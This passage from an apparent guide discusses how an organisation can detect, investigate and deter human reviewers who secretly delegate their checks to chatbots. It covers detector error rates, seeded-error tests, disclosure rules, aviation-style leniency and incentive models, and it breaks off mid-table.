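A flagged reviewer can also be tested with ten seeded errors, and fails by catching four or fewer. At the catch rates first assumed for this test (80% for readers, 20% for the chatbot), about 97% of delegators fail, against 0.6% of honest reviewers. Failing multiplies the odds that the reviewer delegated by about 150, which leaves roughly a 1 in 850 chance that a flagged reviewer is innocent. A flagged reviewer who passes has about an 84% chance of being innocent.

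With other catch rates, the same failure can mean very little, or even count in the reviewer's favour:

| Readers catch | Chatbot catches | Chance of innocence after a flag and a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 44% | 20% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 15% |
| 44% | 71% | 70% |

In the last row, the chatbot finds more errors than people do, so a low score suggests that a person did the work.

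Multiplying the odds is valid only if the two signals are independent once we know whether the person delegates. An honest reviewer whom the detector flags must be no more likely to fail the seeded test than any other honest reviewer. That may well be false, because tired people may both polish carelessly and overlook errors. If 10% of flagged honest reviewers failed the test, instead of 0.6%, the chance of innocence would be about 1 in 55 rather than 1 in 850.

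A second text detector is a worse choice because it analyzes the same text. If GPTZero's errors were independent of Pangram's, there would be a 0.6% chance that a reviewer flagged by both is innocent. If both detectors wrongly flag the same polished reviews, the chance stays at about 15%.

### From a flag to a finding

Schnell separates four claims that people tend to confuse: the text resembles AI writing, an AI produced it, this person used the AI, and doing so broke the rules. Each needs its own evidence. Showing delegation also requires evidence that the AI made the judgement, since a reviewer may reach a verdict without AI and then have a chatbot write the reasons.

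Before accusing anyone, a colleague should read the flagged reviews against the case files and look for evidence that anyone can verify, such as a reason that cites a document missing from the file, or a template that explains the odd wording. Guessing whether the prose sounds artificial adds little, because people probably rely on the same signs as the detector. ICLR relied on verifiable evidence when it checked papers submitted to its 2026 conference for invented references. Its software wrongly flagged some real references, such as those whose titles authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at every paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal against a rejection.

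The unit then needs a second kind of evidence, such as the reviewer's results on seeded errors or records of which files the reviewer opened. It should collect this before speaking to the reviewer, because the reviewer may work differently afterwards.

Next, the reviewer sees the evidence and responds to it. Schnell points out that a questioner can base each question on the last answer, whereas a detector has only the finished text. The conversation may also reveal an innocent explanation that nobody had thought of.

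The decision should be made by someone who is outside the reviewer's line of management and did not run the tests. The person who ran the tests already has a theory, and a manager who set a quota of 50 cases has a motive to blame the reviewer instead of the quota. Any appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision. Without an appeal, an organisation has little chance of discovering its mistakes.

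All of this depends on a written rule. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who had chaired or helped run AI and human–computer interaction conferences, nine of whom pointed to a lack of clear, enforceable policies. One said that without a policy it is hard to justify acting on a suspicion. If the unit has never told reviewers which steps are "human only", its first response to a flag should be to tell them.

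### How much proof each response needs

The more a mistake would hurt the reviewer, the stronger the evidence should be. These standards are suggestions, and employment law or a contract may demand more:

| Response | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Redo the work | One credible flag |
| Retraining or closer supervision | Delegation is more likely than not, after hearing the reviewer |
| Dismissal or a public penalty | Near certainty that the reviewer knowingly broke a clear rule, normally from an admission or two independent kinds of evidence |

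Redoing a flagged reviewer's work requires little proof because it protects the people affected by the decisions and accuses nobody. At the error rates assumed earlier, 50 cases from a reviewer who delegated to a chatbot contain about three wrong decisions that the chatbot let through. Finding them takes another reviewer a day, and the check can be worthwhile even when the first reviewer is probably innocent.

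A single flag isn't enough for dismissal. If the unit sacked everyone the detector flagged in the one-review sample, it would expect to sack one innocent person along with six delegators. ICML could defend relying on planted markers alone because it had banned all AI use and false matches were extremely unlikely. The same match wouldn't justify dismissal in a workplace that lets staff polish their writing with AI.

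*We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* (Chalhoub, 2025) recommends guidance and correction for "first-time or inadvertent breaches" and stronger penalties for repeated or deliberate ones. But a first breach can also be deliberate, and undisclosed delegation usually is. A reviewer who secretly delegated 300 cases has also committed repeated breaches, even if they were caught only once.

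### Secrecy and the right to answer

OpenAI's contractors keep the signs of AI use secret from raters so that raters can't hide them. But a rater who hears only that their work seems inauthentic won't know to point out that they have always used em dashes, or that the suspicious paragraph came from an approved template.

An organisation can reduce this conflict by choosing evidence that it can reveal without weakening later tests. ICML drew new marker phrases for each paper, so showing a reviewer the phrases from one paper doesn't help anyone evade detection on the next. A unit can likewise show a reviewer the seeded errors they missed and then stop using those errors. It can keep future seeds and detection thresholds secret while telling the reviewer which cases are in question, what kind of test it used and how often that test is wrong.

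Stylistic signs are harder to disclose because reviewers who learn them can avoid them from then on. They are also weak evidence, so an organisation loses little by using them only to decide what to investigate. It shouldn't dismiss someone based on evidence it won't show them.

The law may limit the employer's choice. UK workers can request the personal information that monitoring collects about them, according to Professional Security's *ICO on workplace monitoring*. The Uber ruling also rejected trade secrets as an excuse for withholding information. It suggests that dismissing a reviewer on a detector's score may be a solely automated decision if nobody meaningfully examines the evidence.

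### Limits on watching staff

In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance. The company's software recorded websites and programs, took regular screenshots and tracked idle time, according to PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025). It counted someone as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without typing or moving the mouse, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The company also filmed staff continuously, with sound, so the fine doesn't show that each practice would be illegal by itself. A similar tool would count a reviewer as idle if they spent 20 minutes reading a long file.

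Under UK rules, as the ICO (2023) explains them, monitoring must be necessary and proportionate. Employers must have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means, and tell workers what they monitor and why. Covert monitoring is rarely justifiable. An employer can announce that some cases contain seeded errors without saying which ones, which intrudes far less than recording everyone's screen. Searching for AI tools on a reviewer's own phone would be much harder to defend.

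Monitoring may not reduce rule-breaking either. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. In the 11 samples that measured counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting an employer's resources, monitored people did slightly more of it (a correlation of 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.16). Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01), but monitored people were slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10).

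A correlation of 0.09 explains less than 1% of the differences between people. It also doesn't show that monitoring caused the behaviour, since employers may monitor more where staff already break rules. Results varied so much between studies that monitoring may well be associated with less rule-breaking in some workplaces. In an experiment with 200 US employees, described by Fortune (2022), researchers concluded that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave that responsibility to whoever is watching, which may explain the average result.

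None of these studies measured delegation to AI, but they give an employer reason to doubt that more surveillance will automatically produce more honest checks. They also give an employer reason to test added surveillance on part of the staff before extending it to everyone.

### Leniency for people who report themselves

Even a good investigation will miss some delegators, and often only they know which cases they passed to a chatbot. An organisation could learn more by promising leniency to people who come forward. The most useful experience with such promises comes from aviation.

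In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. General Aviation News (2012) recounts that a United crew had reported an earlier close call, but the warning reached only United's pilots. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in response. Pilots distrusted the FAA, which could punish them, and the programme's later director said it received no reports.

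In 1976, NASA took over collecting aviation safety reports as a neutral party. It removed names from the reports, and the FAA agreed to waive most penalties. NASA received 16,000 reports in less than three years, more than twice the expected rate, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). More than 11,000 involved human error.

Denmark's experience also suggests that fear keeps people quiet. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced its aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. The next year, the authority received half as many reports as in 1996 (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). A law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive, and reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75% (Denmark, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil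 Aviation*, 2003). Because the law made all three changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to immunity from punishment. In the Netherlands, reports from air traffic controllers fell by half after prosecutors took three of them to court over an incident in 1998, even though the court imposed no punishment (Moxon).

These figures count reports and don't measure how many accidents were avoided. But reports can reveal causes that punishment would not. Danish analysts traced most runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Reports of delegation might similarly point to one team with an impossible caseload.

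The comparison with aviation is weakest on intent. The US scheme protects only violations that were inadvertent or not deliberate, according to the magazine Flying. Denmark's air traffic control provider withholds protection for gross negligence, which SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes as "direct repudiation of duties". That phrase fits a reviewer who secretly hands over the judgement. Aviation therefore supports leniency towards mistakes, but extending it to deliberate delegation is risky. Pilots also have more to gain from immunity, because other pilots or controllers may have seen what happened. A delegator who expects never to be caught has little reason to confess, so an offer of immunity probably needs a real chance of detection to work.

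Leniency can also invite abuse. The FAA complained in 1979 that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, compared with 324 completed. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman's review blamed more than a quarter of the blocked cases on the FAA's own delays in asking NASA whether a report existed. The eventual compromise let the FAA record a violation but not penalise the person who had reported it, and removed protection from colleagues who hadn't reported.

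The invented unit could adapt that compromise. A reviewer who came forward before an investigation began, and listed the delegated cases as fully as possible, would keep their job and face no public penalty. The report would go to someone outside the line of management. The unit would still redo the cases and could require retraining, but not as punishment. The protection should apply only once, or a reviewer could delegate for months at a time and confess whenever an audit seemed close.

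## Write a disclosure rule that people will follow

Reviewers can't admit a breach, or avoid one, unless they know what the organisation expects them to report. A disclosure rule makes this clear by requiring them to state whether and how they used AI. Most of the evidence on such rules comes from scientific journals, and it is discouraging. It covers both authors, who may usually use AI if they disclose it, and reviewers, whom some journals forbid from using it at all.

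### Authors seldom disclose

In April 2024, the publisher BMJ Group began requiring authors to disclose and describe their use of AI. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7%) of 25,114 papers submitted to 49 of the publisher's journals by November. In surveys at the time, 50–76% of researchers said they used AI, but the questions covered research in general, so a researcher could truthfully answer yes to the survey and no for a particular paper.

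The JAMA Network, which publishes medical journals, also asks every author whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI in Medical Journals*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of its journals between September 2023 and May 2025. The rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that time.

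The American Association for Cancer Research offers a better comparison because it ran a text detector on its authors' abstracts. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale found AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to ten of the association's journals in 2024. The detector had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. Fewer than 25% of the authors who used AI disclosed it, although the publisher required them to, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

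The largest study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025, published in PNAS according to Times Higher Education), classified the policies of 5,114 journals. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. AI text spread at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it.

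About two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since 70% of the journals had one, a policy doesn't seem to have made disclosure more likely. This comparison is rough because journals differ in size and some had only just adopted their policies. The 40-to-1 ratio probably overstates how much authors conceal, because He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, while a few journals collect them in a cover letter or an online form. They also couldn't distinguish text that AI had polished from text it had written, and many authors may not think polishing needs a mention.

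### Reviewers under a ban

The cancer journals banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale screened 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. They report that detections fell by more than 50% after the ban, "from 46 to 34", but that is only a 26% drop. Both figures could be right if the 50% refers to a rate and the journals received about 50% more comments in the later quarter. Otherwise one of them is wrong. If the counts are right, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

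The fall, whatever its size, didn't last. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, or 4.8%. That averages 87 a quarter, nearly twice as many as just before the ban. The ban may still have slowed the growth, and ICML's randomised comparison suggests that a ban can reduce AI use even when many reviewers ignore it.

The JAMA journals forbid reviewers to use AI and also ask them whether they did. No more than 0.9% of reviewers at any of the journals said yes. Perlis and colleagues suggest that the prohibition may explain the low rate, but this could mean either that reviewers obeyed it or that they hid their AI use to avoid admitting a violation.

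Allowing some uses doesn't solve the problem either. In ICML's anonymous survey, Kim and colleagues found that 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it explicitly forbade, compared with 22.5% who admitted any use under the ban. ICML let many reviewers choose their policy, so the permissive group probably included more people who like using AI. The gap may also arise because a reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot can easily ask a forbidden question. A rule that allows some uses therefore has to make the forbidden ones very easy to recognise.

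None of these studies measured how often reviewers disclose permitted AI use, which is what the invented unit most needs to know. The nearest substitute is how often journal authors disclose theirs. That may underestimate disclosure in the unit, which employs its reviewers and sees them every day, whereas a journal rarely deals with an author more than a few times and can't see how they work.

### What people lose by disclosing

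Some people don't disclose their use of AI because they don't know which uses they should declare. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes design sessions in which 11 participants sketched disclosure forms. Several wanted "a clear threshold" for what to declare. Others said they would keep a statement vague, or make one only if the AI's contribution was substantial, because they worried about what readers would think.

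People have reason to worry about disclosing AI use. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in people who didn't. Students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers dropped 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The underlying paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

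In a later experiment, Schilke and Reimann (2026, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*) examined why disclosing AI use can lower trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 among those who saw the disclosure and 2.81 among the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Participants who saw the disclosure found the director's way of working less typical, and this seems to have made the director look less committed and less sincere. A second experiment found the same pattern.

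The experiment had 94 participants, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the measured one. A dismissal written by AI is also more offensive than most uses of AI at work. The people who saw the loading symbol had no reason to think of AI, so the experiment compares a director known to have used it with one who seemed not to have. The lost trust is therefore partly a reaction to the AI use itself, which disclosure only revealed. Reviewers deciding whether to disclose still risk that loss, because they too are choosing between being known to have used AI and seeming not to have.

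### The penalty may fade where AI is normal

In a study at a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers as 9% less competent when the engineers had used AI on the same code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, did not find this penalty at Microsoft. They had 447 engineers each review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use changed ratings of the author's competence by only 0.07 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. But the engineers thought less of identical code when it was labeled as a junior colleague's.

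Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. At the Chinese company, only 41% of reviewers had adopted it, and the penalty came almost entirely from those who hadn't. Both studies therefore fit the explanation that people who use AI are less likely to penalize others for using it. However, Butler and colleagues didn't check whether the engineers had noticed the note. Engineers mentioned AI in only 28 of 238 written comments on code labelled as AI-assisted, so some may have missed the label, which would have hidden a real penalty.

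An organisation could therefore reduce the penalty for disclosing permitted uses by making those uses routine. If every reviewer in the example unit uses the same tool to find documents, a reviewer who discloses it reveals nothing unusual. This wouldn't and shouldn't work for the judgement itself, because someone who relies on a human check has good reason to trust it less after learning that a chatbot made the decision.

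### Managers who couldn't tell

Many employees care most about their managers' opinion. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, ran an experiment with managers at a major consulting firm. Two master's students, acting as junior analysts, wrote research briefs for four fictional clients without AI, then revised each brief with ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers randomly divided managers from the firm's legal, audit and advisory work between two rooms, where the managers rated both versions. The researchers told the 43 managers in one room which version had involved ChatGPT, but did not tell the 49 in the other.

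The managers who weren't told whether the analysts had used ChatGPT couldn't reliably identify the briefs revised with it. They believed that the analysts had used it for 77.6% of those briefs and 73.5% of the briefs written without it. They rated the revised briefs 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale. The managers who were told rated the revised briefs only 0.17 points higher, which could be chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of using AI disappeared once the analysts' use was disclosed, but the difference between the two groups of managers could also be chance.

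The effect on perceived effort is much clearer. Managers who knew about ChatGPT estimated that the revised briefs had taken about 27% fewer hours than the originals. The revised briefs had actually taken more, because the analysts spent extra time revising the originals after writing them. An analyst who discloses AI use could therefore get less credit for more work, and a manager who believes the work is quick may assign more of it.

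The analysts didn't gain the managers' trust by staying silent either, since most managers suspected AI use in whatever they read. A disclosure can settle such doubts. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about who had written abstracts that had no disclosure. Adding a disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts more trustworthy. But in the consulting experiment, managers who had been told that a brief involved no AI still believed it did 44% of the time.

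### When honesty pays

These results suggest a simple way to think about a reviewer's choice. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs the reviewer $c$ in trust, that being exposed costs $e$, and that the chance of exposure is $p$. Someone who cares only about these costs will disclose if

$$p>\frac{c}{e}.$$

If being exposed is twice as bad for someone as disclosing, staying silent is the better choice until the chance of exposure passes 50%. Few journals expose anywhere near half of undisclosed use. A rule can raise the chance of exposure ($p$) with audits, raise the harm from exposure ($e$) with penalties, or lower the harm from disclosure ($c$) by making sure nobody suffers for a permitted use. Lowering $c$ is the safest, because heavier penalties also fall on people whom a test wrongly flags. If disclosing does no harm, even a small chance of exposure is enough to make it the better choice.

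The six delegators in the invented unit have more to lose by disclosing, because they would lose the time they save as well as their manager's trust. A disclosure rule alone probably won't make them confess. But it can stop honest reviewers from hiding harmless uses, so that undisclosed uses stand out, and it can remove the excuse that the rules were unclear.

### What to ask, whom to tell and when

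The most important question is whether an AI gave an opinion on the case. The unit should ask every reviewer this, and list permitted uses separately. If it asked "Did you use AI?" instead, most of the answers would be about wording. Of the BMJ authors who disclosed AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing. Among hundreds of such statements a day, the few that reported an AI's opinion on a case would be easy to miss.

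Anyone who relies on the decision needs to see the answer, including a person who appeals it and anyone who checks it later. How much detail to show them is less obvious. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of news readers, found that detailed statements about AI use reduced trust but one-line statements didn't. Still, about two-thirds of the readers preferred the detailed statements, and most of the others wanted the option to see the details. Both kinds also led readers to check the sources more often, which is useful in oversight. A one-line statement on the file, with details available on request, seems a sensible compromise.

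The reviewer's manager needs to know less. A manager has to know what happened in a case to respond to a problem in it, but a monthly ranking of reviewers by AI use would encourage the mistake that the consulting managers made about effort. In an experiment described below, NeurIPS avoids a similar bias by not telling the senior reviewers who rate each review whether its writer had AI help.

The best time to ask reviewers whether they used AI is when they record the verdict. People who check 250 cases a week won't remember in December what they did in October, and a yearly pledge doesn't show which cases they used AI for. Late disclosure also harms the organisation more. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people judged a public health message written by AI. Disclosing the AI use at the outset made the message less credible but didn't reduce the institution's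 credibility. When the AI use came out afterwards, people trusted the source much less.

Filling in a 20-second form for every case would take almost 17 minutes of each reviewer's day, and after a week most reviewers would fill it in without reading it. The unit can avoid this by putting the statement on the button that records the verdict and having software list the permitted uses.

### A signature or a log?

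A signed statement takes little effort and works for any kind of AI use, but it depends on honesty. Some participants in the sessions behind *AI Disclosure with DAISY* called disclosure an "honour" system because nobody verified it. ICML's reviewers made such a statement, and the hidden markers still caught 506 of them breaking the rule. Signing made the breach much harder to excuse, because no reviewer could claim they had never heard of the rule.

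Even true statements don't fully convince people. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people to count emojis in a grid, and some could get the answer from a language model. Then 491 other people could spend their own money to reduce these workers' bonuses, with each penny spent destroying five. They destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had visibly used the model for all five tasks. They destroyed 9.7% if the worker had visibly not used it and 11.5% if the worker only said so, a small but statistically clear difference. Workers who admitted using the model every time lost 32%, slightly less than those whose use was visible.

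Vicario, director of research integrity at the scientific publisher Frontiers, faced this doubt after writing an article for the blog The Scholarly Kitchen. Vicario argued that bans push reviewers' use of AI "under the radar", and called for disclosure without penalty and for AI use that editors can audit. According to a note at the end, Claude had helped to polish the text, but one reader still asked whether a language model had written it. An editor replied that the blog's staff had seen the article go through several rounds of revision and knew that AI hadn't written all of it. The editor could point to a record of the work, which the note alone didn't provide.

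An official AI tool can keep such a record automatically. The organisation chooses a model, builds it into the software that reviewers already use, and stores their questions and its answers. NeurIPS (2026) designed an experiment for its 2026 conference with such a tool, built into the reviewing website. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, use the tool freely, or use it with structured guidance. The tool logs every exchange, with random codes in place of names. The experiment includes only reviewers who consent and papers whose authors have agreed.

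NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published any results yet. The results should show what reviewers ask an AI for and whether its help improves their reviews. They will be less informative about honesty, because volunteers whose names aren't in the log have little reason to hide their AI use, and a reviewer assigned to work without AI could still open another chatbot. NeurIPS could use the hidden markers it also used in 2026 to check whether reviewers with the official tool paste papers into outside chatbots less often than those without it.

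The official tool also simplifies the rule. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs". A reviewer can follow that without deciding what counts as AI or how much use is substantial.

The table compares what a signature and a log would reveal in the invented unit:

| What the reviewer does | Signed statement | Official tool's log |
|---|---|---|
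| Asks the official tool to explain a term | Mentions it if the reviewer remembers | Records the question |
| Asks the official tool whether to approve | Reveals it only if the reviewer is honest | Records the request, which the tool can also refuse |
| Asks a chatbot on a phone whether to approve | Reveals it only if the reviewer is honest | Records nothing |
| Approves without reading | Reveals it only if the statement covers reading the file | Records nothing |

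The log's main weakness is that it misses chatbots reviewers use on their phones. An empty log could mean that the reviewer worked alone, used another chatbot or did nothing, so the unit must not treat it as proof of a human check. If managers can browse the log, more reviewers might switch to their phones, because the log would show every question they were embarrassed to ask a colleague.

But a log can also protect reviewers, which gives them a reason to use the official tool. If a text detector flags a polished review, a reviewer who used the official tool can show the draft that went in and the text that came out, while one who used a private chatbot may have no record to show. The unit therefore needs both the log, to cover permitted uses, and the statement, to cover any use the log doesn't record.

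### A model rule

The rule below is for the invented unit of 40 reviewers. It follows the marks suggested earlier for each step of the check. The unit would need to adapt it to local employment and data protection law.

1. You decide every case yourself. Don't ask an AI whether a decision is right, which verdict to give or what reasons would support one. Don't let an AI summary take the place of the file.
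2. You may use the unit's AI tool to find documents and rules, to explain terms and to check calculations. Once you have recorded your verdict and written your reasons, you may also use it to polish the wording. Don't put case material into any other AI tool. You needn't report the use of a spelling checker.
3. The button that records your verdict reads: "I examined this file and decided this case myself. No AI gave me an opinion on it." If that isn't true, press "Pass to a colleague" instead. Nobody will penalise you for passing on a case.
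4. The tool lists your permitted uses on the file. If the list is wrong or incomplete, correct it within five working days. Corrections carry no penalty.
5. The file shows one line about AI, such as "A person decided this case, with AI help in finding documents." Anyone entitled to see the file may ask for the details.
6. The unit won't use your permitted AI use to judge your performance, set your pay or raise your caseload.
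7. An auditor outside your line of management reads the log for two of your cases each week, chosen at random, and for any case under appeal or investigation. You can read your own log at any time and use it in your defence. Your manager can't browse it.
8. Knowingly making a false statement under point 3 is a breach, even if your verdict was correct. Before deciding that you did so, the unit will show you its evidence and hear your answer. If you report a breach before an investigation begins, the unit's leniency rule applies.

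Point 3 gives reviewers an honest way out of a difficult case. Without it, a reviewer who has already asked a chatbot about the case must either lie or confess. Some reviewers may use the button to get rid of hard cases, so the unit should count how often each person presses it and ask about unusual numbers. The count could also show the unit that it is short of staff. If all six delegators pressed the button instead of sending cases to a chatbot, 300 cases a day would come back, which is six people's work.

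Points 4 to 7 keep the burden of disclosure low and reflect most of what Yang and colleagues recommend for company policies: a duty to disclose, a way to verify disclosure, and incentives that don't devalue work done with AI. Their other recommendation is to share responsibility for the risks, so that employees who use an approved tool as instructed don't bear all the blame for its mistakes. The unit could apply this when the official tool misstates a regulation and the reviewer had no reason to doubt the tool's answer.

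The audit in point 7 covers only 80 of the unit's 10,000 cases a week. If a reviewer asked the official tool for a verdict in one case out of 20, and the tool didn't refuse, the auditor would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one such request within ten weeks. The audit can't catch a reviewer who consults an AI on a phone. The unit still needs seeded errors and the other tests described earlier to detect that, and without them the statement in point 3 would be another honour system.

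Before adopting the rule, the unit could give every reviewer a dozen examples of chatbot use, such as asking whether a document satisfies a regulation or asking for a paragraph to sound firmer, and have them mark each as allowed or forbidden. The first example looks like a request for an explanation but may settle the whole case. If reviewers disagree about it, the unit should add it to the rule and state whether it is allowed, before anyone gets into trouble over it.

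## Change workload, pay and penalties so that people do the check

A reviewer who understands a disclosure rule can still gain by breaking it, because delegating saves effort on every case and a careful check rarely finds an error. An organisation can change this by making checks easier, rewarding reviewers who find errors, or penalising delegation. Economists have calculated how large the reward must be, and the required amount grows as the AI improves.

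### Why a better AI makes checking more expensive

Suppose an employer pays a reward *R* for each correct result. Checking an item costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort, and changes the result with probability *q*. A reviewer who cares only about money and effort will check if the expected gain covers the cost:

$$qR\ge c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\ge\frac{c}{q}.$$

Let *c* be $2, the price of four minutes' work at $30 an hour. Suppose that a reviewer who checks finds every error and one who approves without reading finds none, so that *q* is the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong on 5% of items, the reward must be at least $40. If it is wrong on 0.5%, the reward must be at least $400, because the reviewer must check 200 items on average to find one error.

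Bastani and Cachon, business professors at Wharton, call this the human–AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting a better AI, prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

The total cost depends on what triggers the reward. If an employer pays $400 for every correct result, it pays that amount on nearly every item for $2 of effort. Paying only when a reviewer catches an error is affordable, because that happens about once in 200 items and so costs $2 an item on average. But the employer has to establish each time that the AI was wrong. A reviewer who checks 50 items a day would also find an error only about every four days, and would be strongly tempted by the $400 to dispute borderline cases.

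*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proposes seeded errors as the solution. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of items and pays a bonus to reviewers who correct it. Since the employer already knows the right answers to these items, it can easily tell who has earned the bonus. If it seeds 5% of items and the AI errs on 0.5% of the rest, a reviewer who checks will find errors in 5.475% of items. The reward needed then falls from $400 to about $36.50, and it never has to exceed $40, however accurate the AI becomes.

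This result holds only if reviewers know roughly how many errors to expect, can't recognise the seeds, and don't mind that their pay depends partly on luck. The $36.50 figure also depends on the employer rewarding reviewers for finding real errors as well as seeded ones. If the employer rewards only the seeds, the figure is $40.

The most important assumption is that a reviewer who skips the check finds nothing. That is true of someone who approves unread, but a chatbot will catch some of the seeds. If reviewers catch a share *h* of the seeds by reading, the chatbot catches a share *a*, and the employer seeds a share *s* of the items, the bonus has to satisfy

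$$R\ge\frac{c}{s(h-a)}.$$

If 5% of items are seeded, and readers catch 80% of the seeds while a chatbot catches 20%, the bonus needed rises to about $67. No bonus is large enough if the chatbot catches as many seeds as a reader does, and if it catches more, the bonus pays people to delegate.

### What newer models add

Yin and colleagues also prove that the paradox holds for a wide range of pay schemes. If the employer pays a fixed amount per correct item, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus that depends on overall accuracy, might require a smaller increase. For reviewers who don't mind risk, the proven minimum for such schemes grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, that minimum less than doubles, while the minimum for fixed per-item pay grows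 tenfold. The proof covers only payments of zero or more, so it doesn't apply to fines.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's advice or work the answer out. If the person is right with probability $P_H$ and the AI with probability $P_{AI}$, a rational person accepts the advice when

$$P_{AI}\ge P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta},$$

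where $\lambda$ is the cost of the effort, $\gamma$ the reward for a correct answer and $\beta$ the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs $2 and the reward and penalty add up to $20, the person will accept advice from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. Raising the stakes to $200 shrinks that margin to one point.

Higher stakes can therefore overcome laziness, but they can't stop people from relying on an AI that is more accurate than they are. A reviewer who wants to avoid mistakes may delegate for that reason. An employer that wants independent human judgement has to reward independence as well as accuracy.

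*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose between doing a task themselves, having an AI do it and checking the result, and having an AI do it unchecked. In the model, small differences in how well workers spot errors can switch them abruptly between these options. A unit might therefore see little change as its AI improves, until several reviewers stop checking at once. The model also implies that a worker delegates either all or none of a given kind of task. Most of the reviewers ICML caught seem to have delegated only part of their work, which fits the model only if their papers differed in difficulty or their time ran short. The paper also finds that a change in incentives can help an institution up to a point and then harm it, so an employer can't assume that doubling a bonus will double its effect.

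Reviewers' effort also depends on their beliefs about the AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how such misjudgements affect effort, and therefore whether a more capable AI improves the joint result. In the formula above, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs half as often as it does needs twice the reward to do the check.

All these models describe people who weigh money against effort and know the odds. Real reviewers may also be motivated to check by pride, habit or concern for the person whose case it is, and even those who try hard miss many rare errors. The models are useful for predicting whether a change will make people check more or less, but the dollar amounts are only illustrations.

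### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested their model on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify what was in 30 distorted photographs with an AI's advice. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was better on ten, people were better on ten, and both did about equally well on the rest. Each person worked under one of three pay schemes, all with the same maximum of £1.80:

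| Scheme | Pay for a correct answer | Bonus for a correct answer worked out without the AI |
|---|---|---|
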